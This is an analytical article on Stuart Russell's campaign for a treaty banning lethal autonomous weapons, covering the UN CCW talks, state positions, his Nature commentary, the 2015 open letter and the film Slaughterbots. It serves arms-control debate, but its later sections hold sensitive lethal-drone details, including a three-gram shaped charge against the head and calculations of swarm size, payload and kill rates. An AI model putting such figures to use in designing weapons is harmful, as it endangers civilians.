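# Stuart Russell's testimony and advocacy on autonomous weapons at the United Nations

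## The UN talks on autonomous weapons and how Russell joined them, 2013 to 2015

Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the leading textbook on artificial intelligence. Since 2015 he has argued for an international treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Those aimed at people are known in UN papers as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and among campaigners as killer robots. Russell argues mainly that such weapons would become cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction, because one person could launch any number of them. He first made the case to governments in April 2015, as an invited expert at UN talks in Geneva.

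The talks have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, was still asking states to open negotiations.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

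In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell explains autonomy with a chess program. The people who write the program press "start" but do not choose its moves. The game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before, and the program calculates each move itself. A weapon needs neither consciousness nor malice to be autonomous in the same sense. It only has to pick targets from what its camera registers after launch, which the operator could not have known when launching it.

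A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot picks the target. A missile-defence system is autonomous, but Russell does not count it as lethal because it fires at missiles, not people. A cruise missile may steer itself for hundreds of kilometres, but people choose its target beforehand. The July 2015 open letter that Russell helped to write, hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2015), excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. Its example of an autonomous weapon is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them.

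Russell calls his wording the UN definition, which overstates how settled the matter was. In 2014 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that no internationally agreed definition existed. The ICRC itself counted as autonomous any weapon that can independently select and attack targets. This includes missile-defence systems, which Russell's definition excludes only because it is limited to "lethal" weapons.

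The choice of definition mattered in Geneva because it determined whether such weapons already existed. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015), the campaign's record of the April 2015 meeting, the United Kingdom held that LAWS "do not exist and may never exist". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the same meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention were already in service. Both could be right, since they had different machines in mind. But a government that defines the weapons narrowly enough can support a ban without giving up any it has. The core of the definition has changed little since. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), on which the CCW's expert group had provisional consensus in December 2025, concerns systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

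### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW is a framework treaty whose bans are in separate protocols. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Under the treaty text, reprinted in ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005), a state that joins must accept at least two protocols. A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore take effect without every military power accepting it.

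Campaigners cite the protocol on blinding lasers as their precedent. States adopted it on 13 October 1995, before any army had used such a weapon, and it came into force on 30 July 1998. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who worked on the 2015 open letter, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that as a result no arms company sells blinding lasers. The protocol shows that states can act through the CCW before a weapon is in use. It is a weaker guide to what they will accept, because it covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, a narrow class that armies could do without, whereas autonomy could be added to almost any weapon.

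The larger obstacle is the rule that CCW members decide by consensus, which Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain as the absence of any formal objection. A government can join a consensus while disliking parts of the text, but the rule also "allows a single country to block a proposal" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Ebo and Prizeman credit the rule with keeping the main military powers in the talks and blame it for slow progress. They add that in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body, governments that oppose a proposal can stay silent while one delegation objects, which makes the opposition look more isolated than it is.

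Article 8 of the CCW lets any member propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference on it, open to all states. The treaty itself therefore gives no single state a veto over calling such a conference. Governments have also negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW. When its members could not agree on a comprehensive answer to anti-personnel landmines in the 1990s, Canada invited willing states to Ottawa, and a separate treaty followed. A process that began in Oslo led to another on cluster munitions. But the states with the most weapons may not take part in talks outside the CCW.

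### The legal principles

Much of the argument in Geneva is about international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and, by extension, weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Telling a soldier from a civilian is partly a recognition problem, and machines are getting better at recognition. Proportionality requires someone to weigh lives against an advantage that depends on the commander's plan, and it is much less clear what it would mean for software to do that well. In April 2015 the United Kingdom read out ten questions that its targeting staff ask before a strike, and said that answering them was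 "fundamentally based upon human judgment".

The Martens Clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no specific treaty rule covers. It goes back to the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate there. Russell dated it to 1977 in his May 2015 commentary in *Nature*. That is the year of the version that Human Rights Watch quotes, from the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The CCW's preamble also contains a version of the clause.

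Greece's delegate asked what the legal basis would be for prohibiting autonomous weapons if they could fully comply with humanitarian law. The delegate could think only of the Martens Clause, and Greece doubted that so general a principle could support a new set of binding rules. Human Rights Watch disagreed at the same session, arguing that the ethical objection was the stronger one and that the clause existed to express it.

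Governments that saw no need for new law pointed to weapons reviews. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law before adopting it. The United States never ratified that protocol but conducts its own reviews. India asked how a reviewer could know whether a system was autonomous if nobody had defined autonomy. China asked why states had negotiated the CCW and the Chemical Weapons Convention when Article 36 already existed. Each country reviews its own weapons against existing rules, usually in private, so reviews cannot settle whether those rules are adequate.

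Many states and campaigners adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for what they wanted to preserve. The British group Article 36, named after the review rule, promoted it. In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, the group's director, Thomas Nash, said that human commanders must judge the legality of individual attacks case by case, a requirement that autonomous weapons fail by definition. Israel described human involvement differently in 2015, saying that people would exercise judgment in designing, testing, approving and deciding to use a weapon, which would then operate as programmed. Nearly any properly tested weapon would fit that description.

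That ambiguity helped the phrase "meaningful human control" to spread. By Wareham's count, 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate of April 2015 expressed interest in it, though France called it "too vague" and the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The campaign considered a duty to keep meaningful human control equivalent to a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but most of the states that liked the phrase did not draw that conclusion.

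### From the campaign to the email

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, its case against autonomous weapons, in November 2012. Around the same time, it and other groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a ban before any army fielded the weapons. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report to the Human Rights Council in which he urged every state to adopt a moratorium until new international law was in place. By the end of 2013, 44 states had spoken publicly on the subject. That November, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to hold talks.

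The talks started quickly and committed governments to little. UNODA records the 2015 mandate as "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in the area of LAWS, at an informal meeting of experts with no power to negotiate. Eighty-seven states attended the first such meeting in May 2014. It ended with a report by the chair and no agreed outcome, and in November the members scheduled a second meeting for April 2015.

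Russell's part began in February 2013, with an email from Human Rights Watch that he found puzzling. He sat on the organisation's Northern California committee and knew it for its work on atrocities that humans commit. Now it wanted his support for a campaign against robots. The email warned that a machine might kill children who were playing with toy guns, and that it would lack the compassion that can stop a soldier from killing civilians. (Russell's essay has Human Rights Watch's report growing out of the 2013 UN report. The order was the reverse, and the email itself came three months before Heyns addressed the Council.)

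Russell replied to the email by suggesting that they start with a professional code of conduct for computer scientists, rather than a treaty. It might include a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans," which he thought any normal person would accept. But a code is weak because it binds only the people who subscribe to it, and a government can hire others. Russell writes that he later learned how little arguments on the merits count in arms control. He also came to see the email's emphasis on accidental killing as a strategic mistake. That emphasis invites the reply that a more accurate machine would be acceptable, and some delegations gave that reply.

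Russell already had technical experience in arms control. By the time he wrote the essay, he had spent more than a decade on verification for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the 1996 agreement against nuclear test explosions. Part of that work was a statistical method for inferring where and when an event had taken place from the readings of a worldwide network of seismic stations. He had therefore worked on how to detect violations, a problem that every weapons treaty raises. He mentions this work in one line of the essay and draws no lesson from it, so any influence on his later argument is a guess.

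Autonomy in a weapon is harder to detect than a nuclear test. An underground test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. Russell nevertheless told the Geneva meeting that it should be possible to examine a weapon's hardware or software and decide whether it allowed for meaningful human control.

Other AI researchers were starting to take up the subject, and in January 2015 Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch debated it at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Texas. Before the April meeting, the campaign announced in *2015 CCW meeting on killer robots* (2015) that Russell had agreed to speak there about current and future autonomous functions in weapons.

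### Where states stood in April 2015

Representatives of 90 states met in Geneva in the week of 13 April. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan had already called for a ban, though Egypt did not attend this time. Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them during the week, bringing the total to eight, none of them a leading developer of military robots. Chile suggested a new CCW protocol, and Sri Lanka wanted a ban to remain an option. Accounts of Croatia's position differ. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a campaigner who covered the meeting for The New Atlantis (2015), reported that Croatia unequivocally called for a ban, but he also wrote that he had missed most of the opening statements. Wareham's account is better evidence because it quotes Croatia directly, as saying only that a prohibition "should not be something unthinkable".

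The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel were content with existing law. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), Michael Meier called it "premature" to decide where the talks should lead. He cited Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons and that, in his words, "neither encourages nor prohibits" their development. The British delegation said its government had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons and saw no reason to think humanitarian law was inadequate to regulate them. Israel asked for "an open mind" and argued that prudent use of such weapons might improve compliance with the law. Only the United States and Israel said outright that they might acquire autonomous weapons.

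Most of the other states were somewhere in between. Canada, France and Japan said they had no plans to acquire fully autonomous weapons, but none backed a ban. Germany ruled out letting a machine alone make life-and-death decisions, but asked for transparency measures rather than a prohibition. Russia affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" over weapons, but resisted discussing transparency, which it considered premature. China called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by machines worrisome and favoured precaution. Later in the week, its delegate added that nobody could yet tell whether these would be conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction, which was close to the question Russell had come to raise.

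The campaign's immediate goal was a formal Group of Governmental Experts, since the week's meeting would not produce a ban. The CCW had used this kind of group to prepare its earlier work on landmines and cluster munitions. By that Friday, at least a dozen states supported creating one. The United Kingdom wanted another informal meeting, India was cautious, and the United States said it could accept either option. The CCW's annual meeting would decide on 13 November 2015, and a single objection could block the group.

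## Testimony in Geneva and the appeal to scientists, 2015 and 2016

Russell spoke on the first afternoon of the Geneva meeting, Monday 13 April 2015, in a session on technical issues. UNODA's programme lists two other speakers, the computer scientist Andrea Omicini and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Russell recalls that his job was to clear up what "autonomy" meant, judge whether the weapons were feasible, and weigh the case for and against them. The essay is the fullest account of the talk, but he wrote it years later and some of it may be hindsight. Gubrud's report in The New Atlantis dates from the same week and supports the main technical points.

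### What makes a weapon autonomous

Russell told the delegates that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not hold up an agreement. He explained autonomy with his chess-program comparison, and Scharre made the same comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue. In the text of Scharre's talk, CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), Scharre distinguished a machine's intelligence from the task it performs and from a person's ability to intervene. He thought the task mattered most. A toaster and a mine are both simple automatic devices, but only the mine kills people. Russell and Scharre disagreed about policy, but both held that a weapon can be autonomous without being intelligent.

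Some governments did not accept this. At the next meeting, in April 2016, the United Kingdom reserved the term for a system "capable of understanding, interpreting and applying high level intent and direction". Neither a chess program nor a quadcopter that hunts for people who match a photograph would qualify, because neither understands the intent behind its task. Russell was right that the concept is simple, but he underestimated how much the definition mattered to governments.

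### Whether anyone could build one

Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners warned that autonomous weapons "could be developed within 20 to 30 years". Russell could not understand why they put it so far off. His colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops", and Britain's Ministry of Defence considered some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now" for some scenarios. Russell argued for the shorter estimate by showing that each part such a weapon needs already existed.

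An autonomous weapon needs a platform, and many were already available. Quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors, ranged in size from three centimetres to a metre. Researchers had shown them catching balls in mid-air, flying sideways through narrow slots and passing through windows in formation. Russell played a clip of quadcopters from Vijay Kumar's laboratory building a structure together, with software scheduling all the work.

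As examples of machine perception, Russell cited self-driving cars, whose software could already track people and vehicles in video, and robots that could map the inside of a building unaided. According to Gubrud, he also said that machines matched human performance in recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and could recognise them within milliseconds. Gubrud remarked that people recognise far more than a thousand categories.

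The weapon must also make tactical decisions, as AI systems already did in video games and in traffic. Russell thought this was easier for a weapon than for a self-driving car. He argued that a car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which can always send three. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail to hit their target is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a weapon can also attack the wrong person, and sending three roughly triples that risk.

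Remotely piloted drones already carried guided missiles and stabilised machine guns. A very small aircraft could not, so Russell suggested that it might aim for the eyes or carry a gram of explosive in a shaped charge, which concentrates the force in one direction and could pierce a skull. He regretted that the Terminator, the metal humanoid of the films, had become the symbol of autonomous weapons. Such a machine would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build.

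The people making these forecasts probably had different machines in mind. The roboticists' estimate seems closer for a small aircraft that attacks anyone who fits a visual description, because building one mostly requires combining existing parts. A weapon that recognises legitimate targets better than a soldier does is much harder to build, and Russell himself writes that this was probably not possible in 2015. The longer forecast is therefore more reasonable for a weapon that could comply with humanitarian law, the only kind that governments said they would consider using.

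### Whether it would save lives

Supporters of autonomous weapons argued that fewer soldiers would die if robots fought robots. Russell replied that in that case countries could settle their wars by playing tiddlywinks. He thinks wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction, so a battle between machines would settle little by itself.

This is a good answer to the idea of a bloodless war, but it does not address the narrower claim, which the United States made at the meeting the next day, that autonomous weapons could reduce the risk to people in dangerous environments. An army might well lose fewer of its own soldiers even if the war killed as many people overall. At the 2016 meeting, Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli legal scholar, saw a danger in reducing an army's losses, because a government that expects few casualties may go to war more readily.

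Russell took the argument about civilians more seriously. American and British delegations have argued that automatic target identification would make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. He answered that this assumes armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use remotely piloted drones. If more parties used them, more often and against other kinds of target, more civilians could die even though each attack was more precise. For example, if precision halved civilian deaths per attack, but the weapons were so cheap that armies attacked three times as often, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

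Russell argued that more precise weapons could still kill more people if they were used more often. But he gave no estimate of how often they would be used, so his argument shows only that deaths could rise. A careful army could also ask why it should give up a more precise weapon because somebody else might misuse it. To answer that, Russell needed an argument about what would happen once the weapons spread. He asked the delegates to think about "the end point of the arms race", which he expected to be cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction. He deliberately appealed to national self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrusted one another's morality.

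### Scharre's warning and the delegates' response

Scharre also wanted the delegates to look beyond the laws of war, but he was worried about accidents between armed forces. On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs interacted too fast for people to intervene, and the US stock market lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Opposing autonomous weapons could set off a "flash war" in the same way, because countries are unlikely to share their algorithms. Scharre thought armies might want the weapons anyway, for speed, for operations where an enemy jams communications, or for fear that others would get them first.

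Scharre expected the first autonomous weapons to appear under the sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, where he said there are few civilians or none. On the ground, he said, telling combatants from civilians was too difficult. He was assuming a military that cared about the difference. Russell's small quadcopters would hunt people in cities, where Scharre thought autonomous weapons were least likely to appear first.

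He proposed that countries develop "rules of the road" for autonomy in weapons and did not call for a ban. Gubrud reasonably objected that talks on such rules might legalise the weapons as much as make them safe. But by Scharre's count, at least 30 countries already had defensive systems with autonomous modes, and a ban on future weapons would not address accidents involving those systems.

Wareham records the questions only briefly. Canada asked how autonomous weapons could fit into deterrence, and Cuba asked about their effects on civilians and the marine environment. The United Kingdom asked what to do when every choice is bad and making no decision is the worst. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, asked Russell where AI researchers stood. He said they were in the process of taking a position, and that silence would put their reputation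 at risk. He also said a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI.

Russell writes that the talk made him "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and British. He suspects that the United States and Britain wanted to keep their military superiority. Cuba and Pakistan already supported a ban, and there is no sign that he changed any government's position. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief at the time, later wrote in Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the experts on the panel had urged prompt action. Wareham attributes that appeal to Russell alone, and Scharre's text contains nothing so urgent.

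### The commentary in *Nature*

Russell put his case to scientists in a commentary in *Nature* on 28 May 2015. He wrote that the components of an autonomous weapon already existed and "just need to be combined". He cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as evidence that somebody intended to combine them. Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) was meant to let small aircraft find their own way through cluttered spaces at speed. Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was meant to let groups of aircraft find, track and attack targets together where an enemy was jamming communications.

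CODE's manager compared the aircraft to wolves hunting in packs, but added that they would be under "a single human mission supervisor". Russell dismissed such mentions of a human as "fig leaf phrases" in an interview for Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, published on the same day as the commentary. His criticism was fair for CODE, since nobody can supervise an aircraft they cannot reach. FLA is weaker evidence, because it was navigation research and involved no weapon.

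He also told the magazine that Israel's Harop already seemed to him to "cross the line". The Harop is a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then crashes into it. Russell feared that an enemy could put a radar in a crowded school to trick the Israelis into committing a war crime. The Harop attacks equipment, as do the missile defences that his own definition leaves out, so the example fits that definition awkwardly. Its autonomy is also in doubt. In *How To Save Mankind From The New Breed Of Killer Robots* (2016), the journalist Sarah Topol writes that a human can override the Harop and that an older model, the Harpy, is the fully autonomous one.

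Russell's boldest claim in the commentary is that physics will limit these weapons more than any weakness in their AI. A smaller aircraft is more agile and harder to hit, but it cannot fly as far and must still carry enough explosive to kill. Russell believed that weapons within those limits would still leave people defenceless. He granted that someone would invent countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or swarms of defensive drones, but was reluctant to rely on them. His claim about physics is plausible for an attacker who does not mind killing the wrong people, but AI was still the tighter limit in 2015 for an army trying to obey the law, as his own doubts about target recognition imply.

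Russell ended by arguing that the professional societies in AI and robotics were obliged to take a position, as physicists had done on nuclear weapons, chemists on chemical weapons and biologists on biological weapons. He wanted the societies to debate the matter at conferences, refer it to ethics committees and have their members vote on it. He wrote that doing nothing was a vote for continued development. His proposal was similar to the code of conduct he had suggested to Human Rights Watch in 2013, but he now also wanted his profession to press for a treaty.

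### The open letter and the enforcement dispute

An open letter could be issued faster than any society could organise a vote. Russell and other researchers released one on 28 July 2015 at a leading AI conference in Buenos Aires. The signatories called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" left room for missile defence. They also used the phrase "meaningful human control", whose meaning the diplomats in Geneva could not agree on.

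An early, undated count, reprinted by Ecohustler, listed 3,462 AI and robotics researchers and 18,909 other signatories. When Russell wrote his essay in 2022, the totals were 4,667 and nearly 27,000. He says the researchers included almost the entire leadership of the field. Popular Science (2016) reported in its January/February issue that most of the 20,000 signatories were scientists. The early count does not support this, because only about 15% of the signatories were listed as AI and robotics researchers and everyone else was in one general category.

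The letter brought the subject far more publicity than the testimony had. In *Media Coverage on Killer Robots*, a list made for the campaign, Pattillo (2015) counted 1,821 articles by late August. Many focused on famous signatories such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers. The signatures are good evidence that Russell had wide support within his field, but weaker evidence of what the field as a whole believed, because people who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign.

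Within days Evan Ackerman, a writer on robotics, objected in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that no ban could stop people from building these weapons, because the technology was too cheap and too useful for other purposes. He thought it better to make armed robots behave ethically, and suggested that they might come to do so more reliably than soldiers. Scharre's institute, CNAS, had similarly said in April, in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015), that it expected some states to go on developing autonomous weapons even if a ban largely succeeded.

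Russell replied in the same magazine with Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Toby Walsh. They argued that Ackerman had assumed robots would do the same killing that soldiers do now, in the same places and numbers. They compared this to assuming that armies would use cruise missiles only where they had once used spears. They also saw the case for ethical robots as inconsistent, because its supporters thought that trained soldiers from law-abiding countries broke the rules of war often enough for robots to do better, yet seemed to trust dictators and terrorists to program their robots lawfully.

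Russell addressed enforcement more directly in a later interview with Crowder (2017). He said that chemical weapons are not hard to make and that Syria had made and used some, but that the treaty against them still works because it keeps large quantities off the market. He accepted that non-state groups would find it easier over time to make small numbers of autonomous weapons. That may be acceptable for his purposes, because he mainly fears attacks with very large numbers of weapons.

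The comparison with chemical weapons is imperfect, because quadcopters, cameras and recognition software are sold to the public and nerve gas is not. A treaty could stop arms companies from mass-producing finished weapons, which would matter a great deal, but it would be much harder to stop a government from buying civilian drones in bulk and converting them.

### Davos, Geneva and New York in 2016

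In November 2015, CCW members agreed only to a third informal meeting, in April 2016, rather than the formal expert group the campaign wanted. This meeting, however, could make recommendations to the Review Conference that December.

Russell's first documented appearance on the subject in 2016 was on a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January, with Kane, the roboticist Alan Winfield and Roger Carr, chairman of the arms company BAE Systems. Carr said that removing the human from the decision was "fundamentally wrong" and that a line had to be drawn. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, all four panellists wanted a legally binding agreement, and Russell called the next 18 months to two years critical for getting negotiations started.

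The audience was less convinced. In a poll, 88% of those in the room and 55% of those who voted from outside it said that, if attacked, they would rather be defended by autonomous weapons than by human "sons and daughters". The panel dismissed the result as naive, and the wording was loaded. But the result was awkward for Russell, who was relying partly on the "dictates of public conscience" in the Martens Clause. In *Robots in war* (2016), an article for the World Economic Forum, he wrote that the public knew little about the technology. He expected opinion to change once people saw footage of robots killing unarmed civilians, but by then it might be too late.

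He does not seem to have testified at the April meeting. Wareham counted 34 invited speakers, and Russell's name is not on the official list that UNODA published. Germany and the World Economic Forum held a lunchtime event on 12 April about the private sector's views, which would have suited him. Reaching Critical Will's *2016 CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons* (2016) lists the event but names no speakers, so it does not show that he took part.

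Sixteen states said at that meeting that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia and Israel, as well as Ecuador, Egypt and Mexico, all three of which supported a ban. The United Kingdom thought it "too soon to ban something we cannot define", but Egypt asked what was so difficult about banning the weapons before they existed, and why governments needed policies on weapons they did not have.

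Russell's timetable was much shorter than these governments'. Topol's article, published that August, quotes him as saying that the weapons "could be here in two to three years". He said that no technological breakthrough was necessary and that the timing depended on how much somebody invested. That condition makes his forecasts hard to test. Sixteen months earlier, his colleagues had estimated that such a weapon would take at most 18 months to build, whereas he was now estimating when it might arrive.

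The April meeting ended with a recommendation that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts. Russia called more formal talks premature but did not block the text. On 14 October Russell took part in a side event at the UN in New York, again outside the formal sessions. In December the Review Conference agreed to set up the group, which first met in November 2017.

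## The argument about mass destruction and the film Slaughterbots, 2017 to 2019

The Group of Governmental Experts held its first meeting in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017. Russell brought a short film, *Slaughterbots*, because he had concluded that officials did not understand his warning about mass destruction. He had made the argument at the 2015 meeting and more briefly in *Nature*, where he expected "platforms deployed in the millions", as eeNews Europe quoted him. He explained the steps of the argument later, in interviews and in his essay.

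### From autonomy to mass destruction

Russell starts with the number of people an attack requires. He had heard that a large remotely piloted drone could need up to 15 people to launch, maintain, navigate and aim it, while an autonomous weapon needs nobody once it is in the air. He told Crowder that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each one, and that killing would work the same way: "you can have as much death as you want." Autonomy matters only for large attacks. Russell thinks human pilots would do better with a few dozen drones, but nobody could find pilots for tens of thousands.

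Without a crew, a weapon can also be much smaller and cheaper. Russell imagined a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, which would be hard to hit. He told Popular Science in 2015 that an arms race could eventually bring the price down to $10. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he put the price of a new M1A2 tank at around $9 million, enough to buy 900,000 quadcopters at $10 each. The $10 price is a guess about the future. Choussat (2026) puts the price of the explosive drones used in recent wars at $500, so a million would cost $500 million, which many governments but few terrorist groups could afford.

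Such a small weapon can carry very little explosive. Russell suggested one gram in 2015 and later three, in a shaped charge set off against the head. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram charge on a model head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive. Russell told Breaking Defense that the Swiss had built some of these weapons and found that they worked. The test supports his claim about the charge but does not show that a drone could find its victim unaided.

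Russell also thinks the weapons would be more tempting than nuclear bombs. An attacker could program them to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of an ethnic group, and leave the buildings intact. Deaths could grow from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without any single step that other countries would recognise as the start of a catastrophe. A nuclear explosion, by contrast, is unmistakable, and governments have long planned how to respond to one.

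### The appeal to self-interest

Russell appealed to governments' self-interest with this argument, and he believes the United States has accepted it before. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he describes a 1966 letter in which American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of extermination. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), he adds that Henry Kissinger argued to Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, that the weapons would spread quickly and that enemies would use them on American civilians. Nixon renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start negotiations on a treaty.

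Russell expects drone swarms to spread as the Kalashnikov rifle did. By his count, 75 million Kalashnikovs are now in private hands. He says he heard in the White House that the United States would never use autonomous weapons for mass killing. He thought this naive, even if sincere, because others would get the weapons too.

Russell partly concedes a weakness in the parallel when he says that biological weapons were also difficult to use. Kallenborn, who studies drones and terrorism, said in the same conversation that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly for fear of harming their own side. A swarm that attacks only chosen targets would not have that drawback, so a government would lose more by renouncing it. Kallenborn also worries that accurate drones could make chemical and biological agents attractive to armies again.

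### A million weapons in a container

Russell writes that an ordinary shipping container could hold a million of these quadcopters. He calls the scenario speculative and does not work through the numbers, so the calculations that follow are not his.

A 40-foot container has about 67 cubic metres of space. That leaves 67 cubic centimetres for each of a million weapons, or a cube about four centimetres on a side. With three grams of explosive each, they would carry three tonnes in total. Weight is a tighter limit than space, because the container can carry about 26 tonnes, or 26 grams per weapon, including its motors, camera, battery and charge. In 2017 an American military research programme had an experimental aircraft weighing just under 30 grams, but its own turbulence destabilised it when it flew too close to a wall. A million weapons per container was therefore at the edge of what engineers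 could build. A hundred thousand would be much easier, since each could weigh 260 grams.

If each weapon worked 80% of the time, a rate Russell thinks an army would accept, and each went after a different person, a million of them would kill 800,000 people. Sending three after each person would kill 99.2% of the targets, but a million weapons would then cover only 333,000 people. The weapons would also have to divide the targets among themselves. If each picked at random from a million people, many would pick the same person, and about 550,000 people would die.

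The 99.2% figure assumes that the weapons fail independently. Suppose instead that something such as a closed door or a storm defeats every weapon sent against one target in ten, and that other faults bring each weapon's overall failure rate up to the same 20%. Three weapons would then succeed about 90% of the time, and thirty would do hardly any better.

Several obstacles would affect many weapons at once. Jamming could cut the weapons off from one another or from satellite navigation, even though they need no link to a pilot. A three-gram charge cannot blast into a building, so people behind closed doors and windows would be fairly safe unless larger drones broke in first. Wind and rain could ground a whole swarm of 26-gram aircraft. Their batteries would probably last only minutes, so somebody would have to bring the container close to the victims, and bigger batteries would mean fewer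 weapons in each container. A surprise attack on a crowded city could still kill a great many people. After that, deaths would probably rise more slowly than the number of weapons, because people would stay indoors.

### The film in Geneva

Russell got the idea for the film from his failures to explain the danger in person. A very senior Pentagon official told him that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the computer network in the Terminator films. But Russell had been warning about the people who would use the weapons. He wrote a one-page outline, which the production company Space Digital turned into a script that kept little of the original. The Future of Life Institute paid for the production.

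The film opens with the head of a fictional arms company, StratoEnergetics, presenting a palm-sized quadcopter to an audience. The quadcopter recognises a mannequin's face and blows a hole in its skull. He boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. News reports then show unknown attackers using the weapons to kill student activists and members of Congress from one party. At the end, Russell appears as himself and tells viewers that the film shows what would happen if engineers combined and miniaturised technologies that already exist. The quadcopters are entirely computer-generated, but Russell recalls that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales presentation was real.

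*Slaughterbots* went online on 12 November 2017, the day before the meeting opened. Big Think reported that Russell presented it at the UN at an event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which suggests a side event rather than a formal session. In *The serious stuff*, a blog post from the same week, Cobb (2017) told readers to "be chilled" and wrongly credited the film to the campaign. The film had more than two million views by late December. Russell was pleased that stills from it began to replace images of the Terminator in news articles about autonomous weapons.

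Some people who took the threat seriously did not want a treaty. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver, who also ran a company developing cheap autonomous drones, wrote "I fear the slaughterbots are coming" and urged the US government to fund research on defences. Callender (2017), in *Why the Effort to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ in Warfare Is Misguided*, called the film sensationalist and objected to the whole publicity campaign, which included a website for the fictional arms company.

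Russell writes that at the meeting the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons "cannot exist for another 25 or 30 years". In the 2021 podcast, Russell says 20 or 30 years and dates the remark to "quite recently", so the details are uncertain. He says he replied that three good graduate students, perhaps with help from a couple of roboticists, could take six to eight weeks to build a machine that would enter the UN building, find the ambassador and deliver a package.

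That is a good answer about a single weapon, but a swarm is a much larger project. Russell told Crowder that mass-produced weapons like those in the film would take a crash programme of somewhat less than two years. He gave the same estimate in 2021, when he had still seen no public demonstration of 10,000 drones acting together. The American demonstrations he knew of used up to about 250 drones in fairly simple formations, and he wondered why the technology was not further along. His forecast depends on a government deciding to pay for such a programme. The ambassador's figure, if he meant it literally, was far too long for a small weapon that recognises faces.

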